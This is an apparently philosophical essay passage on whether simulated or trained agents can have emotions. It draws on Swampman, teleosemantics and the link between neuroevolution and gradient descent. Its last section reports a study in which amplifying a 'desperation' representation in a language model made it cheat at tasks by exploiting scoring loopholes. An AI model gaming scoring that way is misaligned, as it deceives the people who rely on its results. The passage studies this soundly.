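The mood that evolved in Anagnou and colleagues' agents has more of the marks of an emotion. Several kinds of event affect it, and it changes both how much an agent eats and how much it tolerates from others. It also fades gradually. If 90 percent of a sudden change remained after each step, about a third would be left after ten steps. Mood can push behaviour in opposite directions, although which direction counts as "good" is arbitrary. Anderson and Adolphs recommend manipulating a state directly to test whether it causes the behaviour, and Anagnou and colleagues did this by adding good mood to their agents.

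So none of these signals clearly meets both standards. The evidence for a function is strongest for hunger and neuromodulation, which have few of the marks. There is little such evidence for mood, which has most of them.

The marks are also fairly easy to build into a program. A few lines of code could add up good and bad events, let the total fade and use it to adjust several behaviours. Anderson and Adolphs deny that imitating emotional behaviour is enough for a robot to have emotions, but they think computers may someday contain approximations to central emotion states. Their marks do not include a history of selection.

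Adolphs has since stressed another feature, priority, which is an emotion's ability to take control of behaviour quickly. He thinks reflexes have priority and valence too, so these features do not distinguish emotions from simpler states. He also suspects that the exact boundary of emotion may be set more by convention than by discovery.

### How the verdict depends on the account

Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, argue that which species have emotions depends on how a researcher defines emotion, and that different definitions refer to different layers of emotional processing. Both points also apply to simulated agents.

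*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) presents the theory that links inherited rewards most closely to emotion. On this theory, genes may specify about 100 basic rewards and punishers, and evolution must balance the strengths of these rewards so that each one sometimes guides behaviour. The prey's four weights are a small-scale example of this balance. When predators became more dangerous, the prey evolved a stronger dislike of them and a weaker reward for food.

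Rolls does not count fixed movements, such as a plant's bending towards light, as responses to a reward. He requires that an animal be able to learn an arbitrary action to get what it wants. The prey seem to meet this condition. If an experimenter swapped the connections to a newborn's left and right motors, the newborn could still learn to flee, because its network starts out random.

But Rolls also argues that emotion is much weaker once an action has become a habit. The usual test for habit is to make a reward worthless, for instance by letting an animal eat its fill, and see whether the animal stops working for it at once. By this test, the prey act largely from habit. They can sense their energy, so they may learn to seek less food when full. But if an experimenter set an adult's food weight to zero, the animal would keep approaching food until further learning changed its network, because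 the weight is not an input to the network.

Singh and colleagues' worm-hunting agent plans each step using its rewards, so it should change its behaviour as soon as eating becomes worthless. Although this agent pursues goals, its reward came from a search in which no candidate descended from an earlier one. The agent with inherited rewards, by comparison, acts from habit.

Paul and Mendl also discuss a stricter account, based on work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which emotions update the value of goals. Rats that have learned to press a lever for a new food do not press harder when they first become hungry. They must taste the food while hungry to learn that it is now worth more. On this account, an emotion connects the animal's immediate reaction to the food with its knowledge of which action produces the food. The prey have no such knowledge to update, because their networks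 map what they sense directly to movements.

Evolutionary psychologists also require an emotion to be more than a reward with a function. Cosmides and Tooby hold that an emotion coordinates many specialised programs, but the prey have only one small network. The evolved mood comes closer because it adjusts two behaviours together, but on a very small scale.

Griffiths argues in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* that shared ancestry is a better guide than shared function to how a psychological state works. Scientists have learned a great deal about human fear from studying rats because rats and people inherited similar brain structures. An octopus also responds to danger, but its response evolved separately, so its mechanisms are likely to look less like ours the more closely we examine them. Simulated prey share no ancestors with any animal, so their dislike of predators can only be an analogue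 of fear, and we can learn little from it about how fear works in a brain.

Griffiths accepts that categories based on function may be useful in ecology. For example, prey in nature and in a simulation might both evolve a stronger dislike of predators when predators become more dangerous, even if the mechanisms have nothing in common.

On the same approach, the predator weights of the simulation's social and solitary branches are versions of one trait because both branches inherited them from the same ancestors. This holds even though most prey in one branch liked predators and most in the other disliked them. Dislikes of predators that evolved in separate runs would be merely analogous, even if they had the same function. Someone who groups states by what they were selected to do would reverse both classifications.

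## Identical agents with different histories

Suppose three simulated agents have identical neural networks. When a predator comes close, each agent enters an alarm state that makes it ignore food, move faster and avoid open ground, and the state outlasts the danger. The agents differ only in how they got their weights. The evolved agent inherited them from a line of ancestors in which the alarm state spread because it saved lives. The trained agent got them by gradient descent. The random agent got them from a random number generator that happened to produce the same numbers.

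Under the strict version of the history requirement, only differential reproduction counts as selection. The evolved agent may then be afraid, but the other two cannot be, even though no one could tell which one evolved by examining the agents as they are now.

For most networks, such a coincidence is practically impossible. Ackley and Littman's agents have only 84 weights of four bits each, yet a random generator would match a given agent about once in $10^{101}$ attempts. But Kanagawa and Doya's prey inherit just four reward weights. If we round these to whole numbers from −20 to 20, there are about 2.8 million combinations, which a computer could generate in seconds. Gradient descent might also reach the same four numbers, since Zheng and colleagues used it to adjust far more complicated reward functions.

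An experimenter could give three newborn prey the same reward weights, untrained network and random events, and they would live identical lives. Varying only the events would produce real duplicates with different histories. The prey have no lasting alarm state, so their penalty for seeing predators is at best a simple stand-in for fear.

The evolved and random agents must get their weights independently. If an engineer copied the evolved agent's weights into a new agent, the new agent would be a reproduction of the old one, and on Millikan's definition its alarm state would have the same function as the original's.

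### Swampman

The random agent resembles Swampman, a creature the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica goes home and seems to write philosophy papers. Davidson held that it would have no thoughts. It could not recognise his friends, for instance, because it had never met them.

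Millikan had already argued in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) explains that Davidson's argument rests on the replica's lack of a personal past, while hers rests mainly on its lack of an evolutionary past. Unlike Swampman, the trained agent has a past in which its states changed in response to experience, so it could satisfy a requirement like Davidson's and still fail one like Millikan's.

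Neander replied to the Swampman case with the example of a Swampcow, an accidental double of a cow. As Millikan reports, Neander argued that biologists define a species by descent and that philosophers have no business changing the definition. By that definition, Swampman is not human and a Swampcow is not a cow. If fear is also defined by descent, a state with the wrong ancestry is not fear, however closely it resembles fear.

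Millikan agrees about species but warns that the dispute could still be merely verbal, like one that William James described. A camper walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that its belly always faces the camper. The camper has gone around the squirrel in the sense of being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not in the sense of being in front of it, beside it and behind it. The two senses usually go together, so ordinary usage never settled which one matters. In animals, a history of selection and the present workings of fear also go together.

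To show that the issue is not just about words, Millikan asks how we can learn about a whole group by studying a few members. Millikan calls a group a *real kind* if there is a good reason why this works. Students can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection removes most harmful changes. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same inner structure. But the only real kind that includes both Swampman and people in general is the one that includes every physical object. We can infer from Davidson's salivation reflex that Swampman has one too, but nothing directly connects Swampman's reflexes with other people's.

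Millikan's argument separates the random agent from the evolved agent's relatives, but it is less effective against the trained agent. Networks that learn similar tasks by similar methods may also resemble one another for a good reason, so they could form a real kind too. The argument does not show that only the evolved kind can have fear. The three duplicates also have the same inner structure, so researchers can study any of them to learn how the alarm state works.

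In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau (2001) uses another comparison to water to defend the view that beliefs and desires require a history of selection. In the actual world, H2O fills the role of a clear, tasteless liquid that is safe to drink. A different liquid might fill that role in an imaginary world, but that would not refute the claim that water is H2O. Papineau holds that states with a history of selection likewise fill the roles of belief and desire in the actual world, so an imaginary Swampman does not refute the theory.

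Papineau accepts that real Swamppeople would threaten the theory if there were many of them. A theorist might dismiss a few exceptions to keep the theory simple, but many exceptions would make it false. Trained networks are real and numerous, so if many of them have states that fill the role of fear, Papineau's defence will not work for fear. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) raises a similar difficulty by restating the Swampman objection in terms of real organisms.

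### Mutation that follows the gradient

The evolved and trained agents' histories may also be less different than they seem. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that, under certain conditions, randomly mutating a network and selectively accepting the mutations changes it, on average, in the same way as gradient descent.

Their program starts with one network and a measure of its error, $U$. At each step it adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, to each weight. If the error falls or stays the same, the program keeps the mutated network. If the error rises by $\Delta U$, it keeps the mutated network with probability $e^{-\beta\,\Delta U}$ and otherwise goes back to the old one. A larger $\beta$ makes the program less likely to accept mutations that raise the error. With $\beta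 = 10$, for example, it accepts 37 percent of the mutations that raise the error by 0.1.

If $x$ stands for the network's weights, their average over many runs follows the equation

$$\frac{d\langle x\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x)$$

Here $\nabla U$ is the gradient, which points where the error rises fastest. Gradient descent has the same equation, with its learning rate in place of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. A single run of the mutation program behaves like gradient descent with random noise.

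The result is easiest to see for a program that never accepts a higher error. Suppose it has only one weight, the error rises with that weight, and $\sigma$ is 0.01. The program keeps only the half of the mutations that decrease the weight, so the weight falls by an average of 0.004 per attempt. With many weights, the average step has the same length and points directly down the gradient, although the program never calculates a gradient.

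Whitelam and colleagues tested this by teaching networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. An average of 100 runs did the same for a deep network with 7,489 parameters. When the mutations were much larger, the two methods no longer matched.

The proof requires the following conditions:

- There is one network at a time, with no competing population and no changes to the network's structure.
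- The error depends only on the network's parameters, once the data or task is given.
- The mutations are very small. The match is exact only as their size approaches zero.
- The comparison is with an average over many runs, or else with gradient descent that includes noise.

The simulated prey meet almost none of these conditions. Hundreds of them compete, some mutations are large, and each animal's success depends on what the others do. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that their reward weights evolved along a path gradient descent would have followed.

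Even where the paths match, the causes of each step differ. The mutation program creates a changed network, tests it, and replaces the previous network with it because it did well enough. Gradient descent never creates a competing variant, which matters to anyone who thinks that a function requires variants that differ in success.

But the mutation program may not meet the strict requirement either. It chooses between a mutated network and its predecessor, and the one it keeps does not leave several descendants. This is closer to differential retention than to the spread of a trait through a population. A defender of the strict requirement can accept everything Whitelam and colleagues proved and still deny that either method creates functions. But the defender would have to explain why emotion should depend on a population when a process without one can produce the same network.

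### Keeping the strict requirement

One reason to keep the strict requirement is that it explains malfunction. Suppose the same damage stops all three agents' alarm states from responding to predators. The evolved agent's alarm is now faulty in the way a diseased heart is, but the random agent's alarm is not. Millikan points out that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If fear is by nature able to misfire, as it does when someone panics at a harmless spider, then the random agent's alarm lacks something that fear has.

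Knowing a state's history can also help us predict what it will do. Papineau imagines a former bicycle being used as a spinning wheel. Its defects may puzzle someone who knows only that it spins cotton, but they make sense to someone who knows it was built as a bicycle. Likewise, an alarm state that evolved among slow predators might respond too late to fast ones, and a researcher who knew about the slow predators could anticipate this.

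However, Papineau admits that someone who knew exactly how the bicycle works now would not need its history to predict what it does. A researcher can read every weight of a small simulated agent, so its history is less useful than an animal's. The duplicates would also fail in the same ways, so the trained and random agents would respond too late to fast predators too, even though no ancestor of theirs had met a slow one.

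The main problem with the strict requirement is that whether a state counts as an emotion makes no difference to what happens next. The three agents will make the same choices, suffer the same injuries and respond to help in the same way, but only one of them will count as afraid.

This is especially awkward if emotions matter morally. Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, a graduate student, asked Papineau whether it would be acceptable to kill Swamppeople for meat, since on Papineau's theory they had no beliefs or desires. Papineau agreed that it would be wrong, because our concern follows the role that beliefs and desires play in a creature's life, whatever fills that role. Someone who took the same view of emotions could keep the strict requirement and still treat all three agents alike. But then discovering that the trained agent has no emotions, strictly speaking, would not settle how we should treat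 it.

### Counting learning as the right kind of history

A more moderate response is to accept that learning can create functions, as Garson and Dretske do. Butlin describes a similar view held by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that when natural selection or learning from feedback makes a feature persist because of its effects, the feature has the function of producing those effects. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably achieve the same outcome in varied conditions.

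Butlin extends this idea to machines by listing what the two processes have in common. Each involves something whose features can change, an environment, inputs from that environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features persist. All five are present when an agent is trained by reinforcement learning to avoid predators. The network's weights can change, predators come into view, the agent moves, and the resulting rewards determine which weights persist. The random number generator had no feedback, so the random agent's alarm still has no function.

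The function of the trained agent's alarm depends on how the engineer trained the agent. If the agent learned from rewards for staying alive, its alarm persisted because it helped the agent avoid predators, and its function is the same as in the evolved agent. But suppose the engineer recorded what the evolved agent did in thousands of situations and trained the network to reproduce those actions. Then the alarm's function seems to be to imitate the evolved agent rather than to protect the trained one, because the alarm persisted by making the network's outputs match the recordings. It would have persisted for the same reason if the recorded agent had been running towards predators.

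Butlin concludes that an imitator of this kind is not an agent, although the reinforcement learner it imitates is one. The reinforcement learner selected its actions partly because they led to better opportunities later, whereas the imitator only learned which output was correct for each input. Both have parts with functions, but on Butlin's account only the reinforcement learner has goals. Widening the history requirement therefore admits many trained systems, but identical systems can still differ in important ways because of their pasts.

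It also creates a puzzle about timing. If the random agent starts to learn from rewards, its alarm may soon persist because of what the alarm does. A critic can ask how a few updates could turn the state into fear when they barely change the agent's behaviour. On Butlin's view, reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. This suggests that a state could acquire a function gradually too. But this makes the boundary of emotion vague, and the boundary still depends on something that need not affect the agent's behaviour.

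Widening the history requirement also makes functions very common in trained networks. An image classifier's response to pandas can have one. This is not a serious problem if the requirement is only a necessary condition for emotion, because other conditions can exclude the classifier. But the requirement then excludes very little, so emotions must be distinguished from other states mainly by what they do.

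### Judging by present organisation

Someone who already needs an account of which causes and effects make a state an emotion may decide that this account is enough, and that the state's history does not matter. By Anderson and Adolphs's criteria, for example, the three alarm states are equally good candidates, because each varies with the danger, outlasts its trigger and changes several kinds of behaviour.

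*What really lives in the swamp?* (Richmond, 2023) gives a reason to think that explanations in cognitive science support this approach. Richmond uses Swampman to illustrate how scientists reason, without assuming that Swampman has thoughts. If one laboratory studied Davidson and another studied Swampman, and neither knew which it had, both could use the same methods to explain how their subject remembers things or finds its way around. Richmond concludes that these explanations do not depend on a history of selection.

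Two teams could easily study one simulated duplicate each, finding out what triggers its alarm and removing parts of its network to see which ones the alarm needs. Their results would be the same, and they would need to know the agents' histories only to explain how the alarm came to be there. That is a good reason to leave history out of explanations of how fear works, but it does not show that history is irrelevant to what fear is. Biologists can explain how a heart pumps without mentioning evolution, and many still think that evolution is what makes pumping its function.

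Some accounts of function don't require a history. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes one on which a trait's function is its contribution to a goal. A new trait that helps a bacterium survive then has a function before any selection for it. All three alarm states could have the function of protecting their agents in this sense. But the account must explain why staying alive is a goal of the random agent, and Butlin's explanation of goals would again require a history.

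Millikan raises a further problem about what a state refers to. Suppose the alarm responds to both predators and harmless decoys. It would usually indicate a predator in a world full of predators, but a decoy in a laboratory full of decoys. If we ignore history, we have no principled way to decide which surroundings are normal. For the evolved agent, we can point to the predators its ancestors escaped and treat its response to a decoy as a mistake, but the random agent has no past that could settle the question.

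Someone who thinks emotions depend on an agent's present organisation could reply that the random agent is afraid, even if its fear is not definitely a fear of predators. People are sometimes anxious without being able to say what about. The reply is plausible for a general state of alarm, but less so for emotions such as jealousy, which seem to need a particular object.

A definition based on present organisation may also be too broad, because the features it requires are easy to program. Its defenders could add conditions for more complex organisation, perhaps including a body that the agent has to keep alive. But the more closely they model these conditions on human emotions, the more likely they are to exclude animals with very different nervous systems, such as octopuses.

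### Emotion representations in a language model

The three responses also imply different conclusions about existing systems. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity that represent emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *The Method Actors*, an essay about the study, strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model much more likely to cheat at tasks by exploiting loopholes in the scoring. When the researchers weakened it and added calm, the model accepted failure instead. The pattern therefore affects the model's behavior as well as representing a concept.

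Under the strict requirement, this is not desperation, because the model has no reproducing ancestors. Anthropic (2026), summarizing the study, suggests that training pushes models to act like a character with human traits, and that they may therefore develop internal machinery that emulates human emotions. A defender of the strict requirement could accept this explanation and say that the model imitates the effects of a state whose function comes from human evolution.

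If learning can create functions, the verdict depends on why training preserved the pattern. Language models first learn to predict text, and representing desperation helps predict what a desperate person will write. That would give the pattern the function of tracking desperation in a text. Butlin argued in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect what they receive next. Later reinforcement learning could have given the pattern another function, for instance if it helped the model keep trying at difficult tasks. Strengthening the pattern in a finished model cannot show whether this happened, but researchers could investigate by suppressing the pattern throughout reinforcement learning and measuring whether the model earns less reward.

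The experiment is more directly relevant to those who judge by present organisation, because it tested what the pattern does now. But an artificially strengthened pattern may have effects it does not have at normal strength. To count as an emotion by Anderson and Adolphs's criteria, the pattern should also outlast its trigger and influence the model's responses to unrelated things.
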